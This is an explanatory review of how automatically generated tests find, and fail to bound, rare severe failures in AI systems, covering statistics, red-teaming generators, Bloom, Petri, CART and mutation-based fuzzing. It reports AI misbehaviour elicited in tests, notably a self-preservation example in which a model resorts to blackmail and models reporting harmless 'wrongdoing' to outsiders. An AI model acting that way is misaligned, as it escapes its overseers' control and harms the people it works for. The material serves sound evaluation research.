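# Coverage of rare, severe failures by automatically generated tests of AI systems

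## Why ordinary testing misses rare severe failures

Automatically generated tests are inputs that a computer program, today usually a language model, writes to test an AI system. Developers use them because people write test cases slowly and AI systems receive an enormous variety of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that a typical evaluation uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions every day. In their own experiments, a model wrote 100,000 queries from a single instruction. Testing with that many queries can reveal failures that a few hundred hand-written tests would almost certainly miss. It does not by itself show how likely those failures are in use, for reasons that are mostly statistical and predate AI.

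A test input is anything a tester gives to the system under test, such as a prompt, a multi-turn conversation, a simulated workplace or a traffic situation for a driverless car. The generator is the model or program that writes test inputs, usually starting from seeds, which are examples, instructions or logged events. A judge (a person, a fixed rule or another model) then decides whether the result is a failure and how severe it is.

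The usage distribution describes which inputs a system receives in real use and how often. Software engineers call it the operational profile, and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a failure rate means little without one. Zhao cites a result in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. The same model would get about 13% of tasks wrong if nine in ten users brought tasks like those in the easier test, and about 41% wrong if nine in ten brought tasks like those in the harder one.

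In symbols, the failure rate in use is

p = Σ u(x) · f(x),

where u(x) is the share of use that consists of input x, and f(x) is the failure probability of that input, meaning the share of repeated runs on it that end in the failure. For a conventional program f(x) is 0 or 1. Language models choose their words partly at random, so for them it can lie anywhere between. A failure can therefore be rare because hardly anyone sends the input that triggers it, or because an everyday input triggers it once in a million runs. More varied inputs help with the former and do little for the latter: *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that an unsafe output with a probability of one in a million will normally stay unseen when a tester draws ten responses per prompt.

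### How often, and how much harm

Severity is the amount of harm a failure does when it happens. A rare severe failure has a low probability in normal use and does great harm when it occurs. The usual way to put frequency and severity on one scale is expected harm, which adds up the probability times the severity of everything that can go wrong:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Suppose a billing assistant gives one customer in a hundred a muddled answer that costs one euro to fix, and one customer in a million an answer that costs 10,000 euros. Each kind of failure adds one cent of expected harm per conversation. A test of a thousand conversations that resemble ordinary use will find about ten muddled answers, but it has a 99.9% chance of finding no 10,000-euro failures and so missing half of the expected harm.

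Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected that multiplying probability by consequence equates an unlikely disaster with a frequent nuisance, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". They preferred to keep the whole list of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Definition of Risk* uses the sum of these products as its main measure but adds a curve of the probability that damage exceeds each given level. The EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of a harm and its severity, without specifying how to combine them.

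Testers therefore need to count severe failures separately. In the calculations that follow, p can stand for the rate of severe failures alone.

### What a clean run establishes

Suppose a tester samples n inputs from the usage distribution, independently of one another, and sees no failure. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. How large could p be without making the clean run a surprise? By convention a surprise is a result with less than a 5% chance, so the limit is the p that solves

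(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications, and stated it for n above 30. The result is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty series of that length would show no failures. The true rate may be anywhere from zero up to that limit.

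A thousand tests without a failure are thus consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 per 1,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure. The last column of the table gives the chance that a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes every test.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a million uses | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
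|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | below 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | practically zero |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to eight public suites of test prompts. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%. For the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, it is 0.14%. Kaur does not conclude that such suites are worthless, and they are useful for finding common failures. If a system fails once in 100 responses, 299 prompts reduce the chance of seeing no failures to below 5%. If it fails once in 100,000, the same assurance takes 299,572 prompts.

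A ceiling on the failure rate is also a poor way to compare models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses this problem to motivate a method for estimating rare-failure rates. It describes a model before and after extra training meant to make a failure rarer. Two thousand runs of each version typically produce no failures. Both versions then have the same ceiling of 0.15%, so testers can't tell from these results whether the training worked.

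Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Language models are far cheaper to run than flight computers, so millions of tests are conceivable, but realistic inputs and reliable judgements are harder to obtain at that scale.

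These figures all assume independent tests, but real suites often contain families of near-duplicates. Kaur uses a standard correction in which the effective number of tests is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation of results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand tests are about as informative as 290 independent ones, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

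### Why the bound does not apply to generated tests

The rule of three also assumes that the tests come from the usage distribution, but generated tests come from whatever the generator tends to write. Kaur gives the example of a system that fails only on a set of inputs that the generator almost never produces and users send constantly. The generated suite finds no failures however long it is, while the system fails in most of its actual use. Without some argument that links the generator's inputs to the users', a clean generated suite puts no upper bound on the failure rate in use. Adding more tests only tightens the bound on the failure rate for the kind of inputs the generator writes.

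Measurements also show a gap between test prompts and real queries. Kaur scored how much vocabulary two widely used suites of harmful requests share with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Prompts within the suites scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic. Deliberate attackers may well send prompts closer to those in the suites, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

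When a generated suite does find failures, its failure rate overstates the rate in real use. Suppose a system always fails in a situation that arises once in a million uses. A thousand inputs sampled from real use have a 0.1% chance of including that situation. A generator that devotes one input in a hundred to it will produce it about ten times in a thousand tests. The developer will almost certainly learn of the failure early, which is the purpose of generating tests, but the suite's failure rate will be 1%, ten thousand times the rate in real use.

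*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing from operational testing. Debug testing looks for failures so that programmers can remove their causes. Operational testing samples inputs as users would send them and observes any failures that occur. Of the two, only operational testing yields a defensible estimate of reliability. It is unclear which leaves the better product after repairs. Frankl and colleagues constructed cases in which each does better, and in some of them the method that finds the most failures finds mostly trivial ones. For driverless cars, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) makes the same distinction and cites research in which operational testing was better even at finding bugs.

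Searching for rare faults can waste a lot of effort. In a study of nine large IBM products that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. But severity can reverse this comparison, and Frankl and colleagues say in a footnote that their model leaves it out. If each 5,000-year failure does more than ten times the harm of the five-year one, fixing the hundred rare faults prevents more harm. This is the case for using a generator to search for rare, severe failures, provided nobody treats the number it finds as an estimate of how often failures occur in real use. A developer who knows how far the generator's frequencies differ from real ones can sometimes correct for the difference by weighting each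 result, which is called importance sampling.

### Three meanings of "coverage"

Developers who cannot give a failure rate for a generated test suite often report its coverage instead, meaning the share of some set that the suite reaches. The word "coverage" has at least three uses.

Coverage of input categories is the easiest to obtain. The developer divides possible inputs into groups, such as by topic, language and type of user, and checks that the suite contains at least one input from each. The developer can always reach 100% because they wrote the list, but the score doesn't cover situations missing from it. The measure also treats one input as representative of its whole category, which is risky for language models. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the prompt format without changing the meaning shifted one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

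Coverage of internal states measures how many of a system's internal states the tests have reached, such as branches of the code in a conventional program or patterns of activity among the units of a neural network. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a tester who has exercised 60% of a program's branches after a week of automatically generated inputs and cannot tell whether any input could reach the rest. Even covering every branch would not show that the program is sound, because a faulty line of code can run harmlessly on one value and fail on another.

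Developers want to know their coverage of failure types, meaning the share of a system's severe failure types that testing has found. They can't calculate this from a test suite because the total number of types is unknown. That total is also not well defined. Frankl and colleagues observe that two teams debugging the same program may make different repairs and so count different faults. A similar complaint about nuclear safety studies was that the worrying scenarios are the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and asking what probability to assign it.

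Böhme borrowed a partial statistical answer from ecologists counting species in a rain forest. If many types have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. Suppose testers have logged 400 encounters with defects, and 8 of those defects appear only once. The estimated chance that the next encounter will involve an unlogged defect is then 8/400, or 2%. In *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) recommend using this figure to decide whether to release software. They call it an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate matched or exceeded the true probability in 53% of runs.

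They also insist that the 2% describes the risk to users only if users had the encounters. If a generator produced the inputs, the figure is the chance that the generator will find something new. In either case, it gives no information about severity. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the same statistics to categories of situation to estimate how much of a system's real use falls in categories with little data. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides the categories.

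### From seeds to a scored suite

Zhao illustrates the whole process with an assistant that answers customers' billing questions from an account summary and a set of policy documents.

The developer starts with seeds, such as logged conversations in which customers dispute a late fee. The generator widens this set by writing test inputs about situations the seeds do not contain, such as an executor questioning charges on a dead parent's account. It also rewrites, or deepens, individual seeds step by step. For example, it rephrases the late-fee complaint, adds a condition under which two refund rules conflict, then adds turns in which the customer takes back something said earlier.

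The developer next runs the assistant on every input, preferably several times, since a single run will usually miss a failure that occurs one time in fifty. The judge reads each transcript and grades the outcome. An awkward phrase ranks low, while disclosing private account details or falsely reporting that a dispute is resolved ranks among the serious failures on Zhao's scale. The developer then scores the suite by the categories it covers and by a diversity metric, which measures how different the inputs are from one another. If the scores show a gap, the generator writes more inputs to fill it, and the process repeats.

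## Generating new scenarios from a few seeds

A language model can use a few seeds to generate situations that the seeds do not contain, because its training text describes far more situations than one team will encounter. Early researchers gave the model a single line of instruction. Later researchers gave it lists to combine, and then a full description of the failure they wanted to find.

### A single line of instruction

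In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a language model from the AI company DeepMind, to generate test questions for a chatbot that was also built on Gopher. (Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.) They gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue, repeating this with random sampling to produce 500,000 different questions. The chatbot answered them all, and a smaller model that the team had trained to recognise offensive text flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%).

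The team then used earlier questions as seeds, putting five into the instruction as examples and strongly favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. The chance of picking a question was proportional to e^(10r), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the earlier ones and were about as varied.

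Reinforcement learning, which trains the generator itself to cause more failures, had a stronger effect. In the most aggressive setting, the chatbot replied offensively more than 40% of the time, a more than tenfold increase. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on what someone would do if they were invisible. The failure rate rose mainly because the generator kept producing questions that exposed the same weakness.

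Perez and colleagues knew that even an unadjusted generator favours some subjects over others, so they generated hundreds of thousands of questions, expecting a neglected subject to come up at least a few times. They also advised developers to look at small groups of failures, since a failure that is rare among generated questions may be common in use. They did not expect the generator to replace human testers. Of the questions that paid testers had written for an earlier dataset, 36% were offensive, compared with 2.3% of those generated from the single instruction, so the two sources probably expose different failures.

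Models could soon write individual questions that were good enough to use. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a follow-up from the same year, crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels on the model-written tests. Controlling what the questions were about was harder.

### Combining lists

*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) set the subject of each request in advance instead of leaving it to the generator. Its example is an imaginary writing assistant with users all over the world, whose developers worry about people asking for help with crimes. A language model first listed dangerous or illegal activities, kinds of text, and regions of the world. A program then called the generator twice for each activity, with three random kinds of text and three random regions, and prompted it to write requests that mentioned local places and came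 from a particular sort of person.

The team's lists of about 70 activities, 74 kinds of text and 26 regions give some 135,000 combinations. The finished suite has 3,269 prompts, so it covers at most 2.4% of them. The generator had to record the region and the kind of text for every prompt and explain why the prompt fitted. Developers can therefore count how many input categories a suite covers without reading all of it.

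Radharapu and colleagues checked the result by counting keywords. Their suite had 0.41 mentions of a region per prompt, while four public datasets had less than 0.03 and an adaptation of Perez and colleagues' method had none. The comparison favors their method because the same lists supplied both the instructions and the keywords, and because the public datasets served other purposes. It also measures the topics of the prompts, not how many failures they trigger.

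Random sampling did not produce an even spread either. Five regions, including Mexico and Micronesia, accounted for 53.4% of all region mentions. How-to guides appeared in 5% of the prompts, while 13 other kinds of text appeared once each. Some of this unevenness comes from the counting, which misses regions that a prompt covers without naming, such as southern Europe in a prompt that takes place in Rome. The team read 120 prompts and found that 96.7% included the intended region, but only 85% used the intended kind of text sensibly.

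### Bloom's four stages

Bloom starts from a description of a behaviour instead of a list of subjects. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, released it as an open-source tool in December 2025. One of its first uses was a test of self-preservation, meaning actions by which a model resists being shut down or replaced. The developers supplied a definition and a single example, a transcript in which a model resorts to blackmail. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe what happens next in four stages, with a language model doing the work in each:

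1. Understanding. The model reads the definition and the example, then writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters. The later stages use this account as background.
2. Ideation. The model invents scenarios. Each one sets out the situation, the instructions that the model under test will receive, any simulated user or tools, and how the behaviour might appear. This is the stage that does the widening.
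3. Rollout. The model acts out each scenario with the model under test. It makes up the user's messages and the results of any tools as it goes along, and stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. Judgment. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. A second judge then reviews the suite as a whole.

Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured it for four behaviours in 16 models, using three suites of 100 conversations for each combination of behaviour and model. They designed and generated the tests in only a few days. In the chart that Anthropic published with the tool, Claude Opus 4.5 has a rate of 0.00 for encouraging users' delusions. Even if none of its 300 conversations reached the threshold, the true rate could still be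 as high as 1% by the rule of three, and that limit would apply only to the kind of conversation Bloom generates.

In Bloom, "seed" means the whole configuration file. The file contains the description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, which are seeds in the ordinary sense, as well as settings such as which model runs each stage, how long conversations may last, and how diverse the scenarios should be.

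The diversity setting, d, is the fraction of tests in a suite that are distinct scenarios. The generator invents these and fills the remaining places with variations on them. With 50 tests and a diversity of 0.2, it invents ten scenarios and varies each one four times. The variations help show whether a result depends on details, but they add less information about the overall failure rate than new scenarios would. If results for each scenario and its four variations have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction for near-duplicates makes the 50 tests worth about 17 independent ones.

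Gupta and colleagues checked the diversity setting by generating a 50-test suite at each of six levels. The suite-level judge, without access to the levels, rated suites generated at higher levels as more diverse. Its ratings do not measure how many of the possible situations a suite contains.

### How far to trust Bloom's scores

Nobody knows how often a real model shows a given behaviour, so there is no correct rate to compare Bloom's with. Gupta and colleagues therefore planted behaviours by writing ten system prompts (standing instructions that users normally do not see), each of which gave a Claude model a quirk, such as flattering users or defending the moral worth of inanimate objects. Bloom held 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its unaltered counterpart, and repeated the exercise three times. The team hid the planted instruction from the models that ran and judged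 the conversations.

Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. For instance, the altered model defended objects in about 70% of conversations, and the unaltered one in almost none. The exception was self-promotion. The team read the transcripts and found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

The test was fairly easy because the planted instruction used the same description of the behaviour as Bloom's seed, and a quirk that comes from a system prompt tends to show up often. A quirk that appeared in one conversation in a hundred would be missing from 50 conversations about 60% of the time, even with excellent scenarios.

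The scores also depend on the judge. The team graded 40 transcripts by hand and compared their grades with those of 11 models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two graders put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.86, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.75 and GPT-5 scored 0.47. The Claude models had an advantage because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes. Opus 4.1 agreed with people best at the two ends of the scale, which is reassuring for a measure that depends on a threshold. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts per behaviour are too few to show how well the judge recognises any particular severe failure.

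The choice of generator strongly affected which scenarios appeared. Gupta and colleagues had four models each write 100 questions for a test of political bias. The questions covered similar topics, but Grok 4 wrote many more with a Democratic slant than the others did, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant, and almost all of GPT-5's were neutral. A developer who used only GPT-5's questions would learn little about how a model handles loaded ones. Results also depended on which model acted out the scenarios. For a quirk that makes the altered model increasingly excitable during a conversation, the altered and unaltered versions differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, and by about 6 points when other models acted out the same ones.

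Seeds also steer the generator towards scenarios like themselves. In a test of whether models favour their own work, adding one example transcript raised the elicitation rate, and further examples of the same kind added little. Without any example, the generator produced a different and equally valid type of scenario. Several similar seeds may therefore give a developer more failures of a kind already known, but somewhat less variety.

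When the team ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scores varied little for scenarios with a very low or very high average, and most for those with an average in the middle. Scores across variations on a scenario followed the same pattern. This is partly because scores on a 1-to-10 scale can average close to 1 only if nearly all are close to 1. Five low scores in a row also do not rule out a rare failure.

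Bloom writes new scenarios each time it runs, even from the same file, so its developers ask users to publish the file with any result. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a later version of the tool, comes with the same advice. Another option is to generate a suite once and reuse it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) requested 40 self-preservation scenarios and used the 36 valid ones for every model it compared. Reusing a suite prevents differences between suites from affecting the comparison, but any gaps in that suite remain in every test.

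### Starting without a target behaviour

Bloom can only measure a behaviour that someone has thought to describe. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), released two months earlier, is meant for exploration. It came with 111 seed instructions, most of them a few sentences long. One has the generator, called the auditor, play a patient who believes that their doctor is poisoning them. The auditor sets up the situation and adapts to the replies. It can also rewind a conversation to try another approach, which Bloom does not do. A judge then scores each transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user and a general category for anything that deserves attention.

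In the first trial, five auditor models ran every instruction against 14 models, producing 555 conversations per tested model. The researchers noticed that some models, placed inside fictional companies, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. They then tested controlled variations and found that models sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean.

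Petri's average scores are much less informative than such discoveries. Anthropic warns that they mean little in absolute terms, because many of the 111 instructions are not meant to provoke the behaviour being scored. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is across generated scenarios. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes a benchmark that draws on both tools and adds human-written scenarios based on documented incidents.

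Petri still relies on people for most new ideas. Its developers found the models of October 2025 poor at inventing realistic scenarios from nothing, but good at turning one instruction into a set of similar ones. Giving the auditor more material can help, but *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an auditor brings out can depend on the context it receives.

### Recording where each test came from

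After a few rounds of generation, a suite usually contains a mix of old, reworked and entirely new prompts. *CART*, a testing system from Microsoft Research (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), gives every test one of four labels.

| Label | How the test arose | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Seed replay | The system sent a stored prompt unchanged | A known weakness is present |
| Seed adaptation | The generator reworked a seed during a scheduled return to the seed collection | The weakness also appears in a new setting |
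| Seed expansion | The generator used a seed while following some other strategy, such as adding conflicting information | The weakness may extend further than the seed showed |
| Self-generated | The generator had only a risk category, a strategy and the results of earlier tests | The weakness may be one that the seeds miss |

Without the labels, a single failure rate would blend these cases together, and a developer could not tell whether a new version of a model had become worse at old tests or had faced harder new ones. Replayed prompts from public benchmarks are also risky because a model may have been trained on them and learned to handle those exact words.

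The labels can also correct a false impression of what a suite contains. Zhang and colleagues took the seeds for one run from three well-known benchmarks of harmful requests, but only four of the 41 tests it produced were seed expansions. The other 37 were self-generated. Without the labels, a reader could assume that most of the tests came from the benchmarks.

CART assigns labels from its records of what the generator received, without comparing the texts. A self-generated test can therefore closely copy a benchmark prompt that the generator saw in training, and a seed expansion may barely differ from its seed. Zhang and colleagues display the seed and the finished test together so that reviewers can compare them.

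They also measured how much the generator affects the failure rate. Seven models each served as generator and as judge, in all 49 pairings, while the model under test stayed the same. The choice of generator accounted for 73.9% of the variation in failure rates and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The remainder came from particular pairings or from chance, which can't be separated with only one run per pairing. The average failure rate was 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as generator and 57.8% with GPT-5.5.

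Longer runs do not remove this dependence. GPT-5.5's average hardly changed, from 57.73% after 225 tests to 57.83% after 285. The average had settled on the failure rate for tests that GPT-5.5 writes when CART steers it towards weaknesses already found. Zhang and colleagues state that none of their rates estimates how often failures happen in deployment.

### Where widening stops

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its scenarios cluster around what is typical in its training text. A scenario that it would produce once in a million questions has a 61% chance of being absent from a set of 500,000. Some settings make this worse. Perez and colleagues restricted their generator to the most likely next words that together made up 95% of the probability, a common way to keep text fluent. A question that requires a word from the other 5% will never appear, however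 many questions the generator writes.

Newer tools have the same habits. In Bloom's test of political questions, Gupta and colleagues changed the generator, gave it examples and let it search the web, yet no version produced a significant number of questions about culture. Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats, and its messages contained 5.8 times as many questions. Such habits make tests less realistic and suggest that thousands of conversations may share a few patterns. Search methods that reward novelty can move a generator away from its usual outputs, provided that they measure novelty in a way that is relevant to failures.

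Lists help keep a generator from overusing a few topics, but they have gaps of their own. Radharapu and colleagues left their lists unedited to show what the raw method produces. Their list of crimes has obvious oddities, such as circuses, landfills, and separate entries for "kidnapping" and "kidnappings". Missing entries are much harder to notice, and a test suite leaves them out even if it covers every combination on the lists. The crime list has an entry for "other crimes", but it doesn't specify which ones. Radharapu and colleagues recommend that people review the lists, but they still expect the method to miss some rare problems.

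A generator sometimes produces less variety than its seeds had. In *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation*, Kirschner and Soremekun (2025) studied a tool for testing conventional software. It learns from real files how often each grammatical construction occurs, generates new files, and keeps those that best serve a goal such as making the program fail. They compared 250 generated files with 500 real ones on each of 20 programs. For JavaScript and for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, the real files were often larger, richer and more diverse. People who write scripts define a variable and then use it repeatedly, but the tool's grammar did not capture such connections.

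Yet the generated files triggered 40 distinct exceptions, which are errors that interrupt a program, while the real files triggered only 15. A small example in the same study suggests why. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers crashes if the second number is zero. None of the eight seeds contains zero as a separate number, and a generator that copied the patterns in the seeds did not cause a crash. A generator that reversed those patterns, making rare choices common, wrote mostly zeros, so its inputs varied little, but they triggered the crash. However, the count of exceptions ignores their severity, so the generated files may have found more faults without finding a more serious one.

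## Rewriting a seed into harder and more specific variants

A developer can keep one seed and change it step by step instead of asking a generator for new situations. Each type of change is an operator, a fixed instruction that turns one test input into another. The developer can chain operators, so a handful of them can turn a plain request into thousands of variants. Some variants are harder than the seed and others reword it, and both kinds can expose failures that the seed does not.

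### The operators of Evol-Instruct

An early and influential set of operators belongs to Evol-Instruct, which researchers at Microsoft and Peking University released in 2023 as a way to make training data. People find difficult instructions tiring to write, so Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *WizardLM*, had ChatGPT make easy ones harder. Five operators add depth:

- Add constraints: add one more requirement.
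- Deepen: ask about the subject in more depth or breadth. (In Evol-Instruct this is one operator, not a name for rewriting in general.)
- Make concrete: replace general concepts with specific ones.
- Add reasoning steps: turn a request that needs little thought into one that explicitly needs several steps.
- Complicate the input: attach material that the answer has to use, such as a table, some code or a database.

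Each operator calls for a version that is "a bit harder" for AI systems but still reasonable to people. All but the last also limit the rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words, so that difficulty rises gradually. The table shows four successive rewrites of a request to a calendar assistant.

| Operator | Request | What it newly tests |
|---|---|---|
| (Seed) | Move my Thursday meeting with Priya to Friday. | Moving one event |
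| Add constraints | Move my Thursday meeting with Priya to Friday, but keep 12 to 1 free for lunch. | Respecting a limit |
| Make concrete | Move my Thursday budget review with Priya and the auditors to Friday, but keep 12 to 1 free for lunch. | Picking out one event, with outside guests |
| Add reasoning steps | Find the earliest Friday slot that suits everyone in Thursday's budget review with Priya and the Lisbon auditors, then move it there, but keep 12 to 1 free for lunch. | Comparing calendars and time zones before acting |
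| Complicate the input | The same request, with a calendar that contains two Thursday events called "Budget review". Priya and the auditors are guests at one, and 40 customers are guests at the other. | Telling similar events apart |

A mistake on the seed is a nuisance, but on the last variant the assistant could reschedule the wrong event and notify 40 customers. The operators are designed only to make requests harder, though, and mistakes on harder requests don't necessarily do more harm.

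Evol-Instruct also has one operator for breadth, which widens the set of instructions by writing an entirely new one in the same field, about as long and as hard but rarer. From the calendar seed it might produce a request to divide a departing colleague's recurring meetings between two successors. Xu and colleagues picked one of the six operators at random in each of four rounds, so a chain of four successful rewrites has a 52% chance of replacing the instruction at least once. These replacements do no harm in training data, but a tester who wants variants of one seed has to leave the operator out.

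The team expanded 52,000 instructions to 250,000. People rated a sample for difficulty on a scale of 1 to 10. The original instructions averaged 3.15, those from the first round of rewriting 5.51 and those from the fourth 6.82, so most of the increase came from the first round. Prompts that users had shared from their ChatGPT conversations scored 4.55, lower than the rewritten instructions from either round.

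Some rewrites fail. Evol-Instruct discards a rewrite in four cases:

1. ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the previous version.
2. The model's answer to it contains the word "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words.
3. The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words such as "the".
4. The rewrite copies phrases from the operator's own instructions, such as "rewritten prompt".

The previous version then stays in the pool for another attempt in the next round. The second rule makes sense for training data, because a model learns little from an instruction paired with an apology. It is riskier for testing, because a short apology may mean either that the rewrite makes no sense or that the system cannot handle a sensible request, which is the kind of failure the test is meant to find.

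### From training data to tests

Similar operators soon appeared in test generation, largely because models had begun to answer nearly everything in the older benchmarks. *AutoEvoEval* (2025) applies sequences of small changes to multiple-choice questions, and *EvolMathEval* (2025) turns existing maths problems into harder ones. Experts had to design the operators for each field, since a demand for faster code, for example, makes a programming task harder but means nothing in ordinary conversation. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore has a model list ways to make a given instruction more complex, follow a plan based on that list, and fix anything unreasonable in the result.

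A rewrite can also make a task look harder while leaving its solution unchanged. *BenchEvolver* (2026) avoids this in programming problems by rewriting the solution first. A model changes a correct program until the old method no longer works. It then writes the problem that the new program solves and runs the program to produce the expected answers.

With the same generator, the solution-first approach produced at least one accepted problem for 45 of 65 seed problems, compared with 29 when starting from the wording of the problem. A separate model judged 97.7% of the accepted problems valid with the solution-first approach and 79.3% with the other. In a larger run that started from hard problems, the average success rate of eight models fell from 87.0% on the seeds to 45.7% on the rewritten problems. Some drop was inevitable because the method accepts a problem only if certain models do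 worse on it. But models not used in the selection also did worse, including GPT-5.5, whose success rate fell from 97.1% to 62.3%.

### Mutating the inputs of research agents

Agents give a tester more places to intervene, because they produce intermediate steps as well as a final answer. *EMBERS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests deep research systems, which break a question into subquestions, search the web repeatedly and combine what they find. Its method is a kind of fuzzing, which means running a program on a stream of altered inputs, called mutations.

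The team first read 384 failed runs and looked for the earliest mistake in each that the system never corrected. In 65.6% of the runs, this mistake was in how the system broke down the question, in 24.2% it was in the searching, and in 10.2% it was in the final reasoning. The team sorted these mistakes into nine types and used them to design nine mutations.

Five mutations change the user's question by making a phrase easier to misread, replacing a name with an indirect description, making a condition less explicit, adding true but irrelevant background, or adding a simple task such as counting or sorting. The other four change a search query in the middle of a run by adding a popular neighbouring topic, adding unrelated words, switching to colloquial language, or using an alternative translation. The system then continues from that point. All nine are supposed to leave the correct answer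 unchanged, and the generator searches the web to check the facts in each mutation before writing it.

EMBERS starts only from questions that the system has answered correctly in three runs. If the system gets a mutated version wrong, EMBERS records a failure. If the system gets it right, the mutated version may become a seed for further mutation, but keeping every such version would soon fill the collection with near-duplicates. EMBERS therefore groups these versions by original question and latest mutation, and keeps a new version only if it made the system take more steps than any earlier one in its group. Li and colleagues chose this rule because failed runs averaged 19.86 steps and correct runs 15.19. The number of steps is a rough guide to which inputs are close to failing, since long runs may just reflect hard questions.

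The next choice is which seed to mutate. With the team's settings, the chance of picking a seed is proportional to

e^(−0.3(g + s/2)),

where g is the number of mutations between the seed and the original question, and s is the number of times EMBERS has already picked it. A new seed four mutations deep has 30% of the weight of an unused original, and one ten mutations deep has 5%. This spreads the effort over more questions. It also limits drift, the gradual change in what an input asks, which becomes more likely with every mutation. Without the rules for keeping and picking seeds, EMBERS found 4.6% fewer failures in a smaller experiment, so their effect on the count was modest. Without web searches by the generator, it found 28% fewer.

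In the main experiment, Li and colleagues compared EMBERS with DR-Arena, which writes new research tasks from live web pages, and RobustAlpacaEval, which only paraphrases. They ran each method for 24 hours on each of 16 combinations of research software, language model and question set. People then checked 384 inputs from each method.

| Method | Recorded failures | Inputs that kept the original question | Inputs that kept the information needed to answer it | Verdicts on answers that people confirmed |
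|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBERS | 8,340 | 93.5% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| DR-Arena | about 2,600 | 28.1% | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| RobustAlpacaEval | about 1,060 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

EMBERS recorded 3.21 times as many failures as DR-Arena but ran 3.11 times as many tests, so its failure rate per test was only about 3% higher. DR-Arena's failures are also less trustworthy here, because DR-Arena is designed to write new tasks but the experiment graded the answers against the old ones. EMBERS's failure rate per test was about 1.8 times that of RobustAlpacaEval, which suggests that mutations based on known weaknesses find more failures than paraphrases do.

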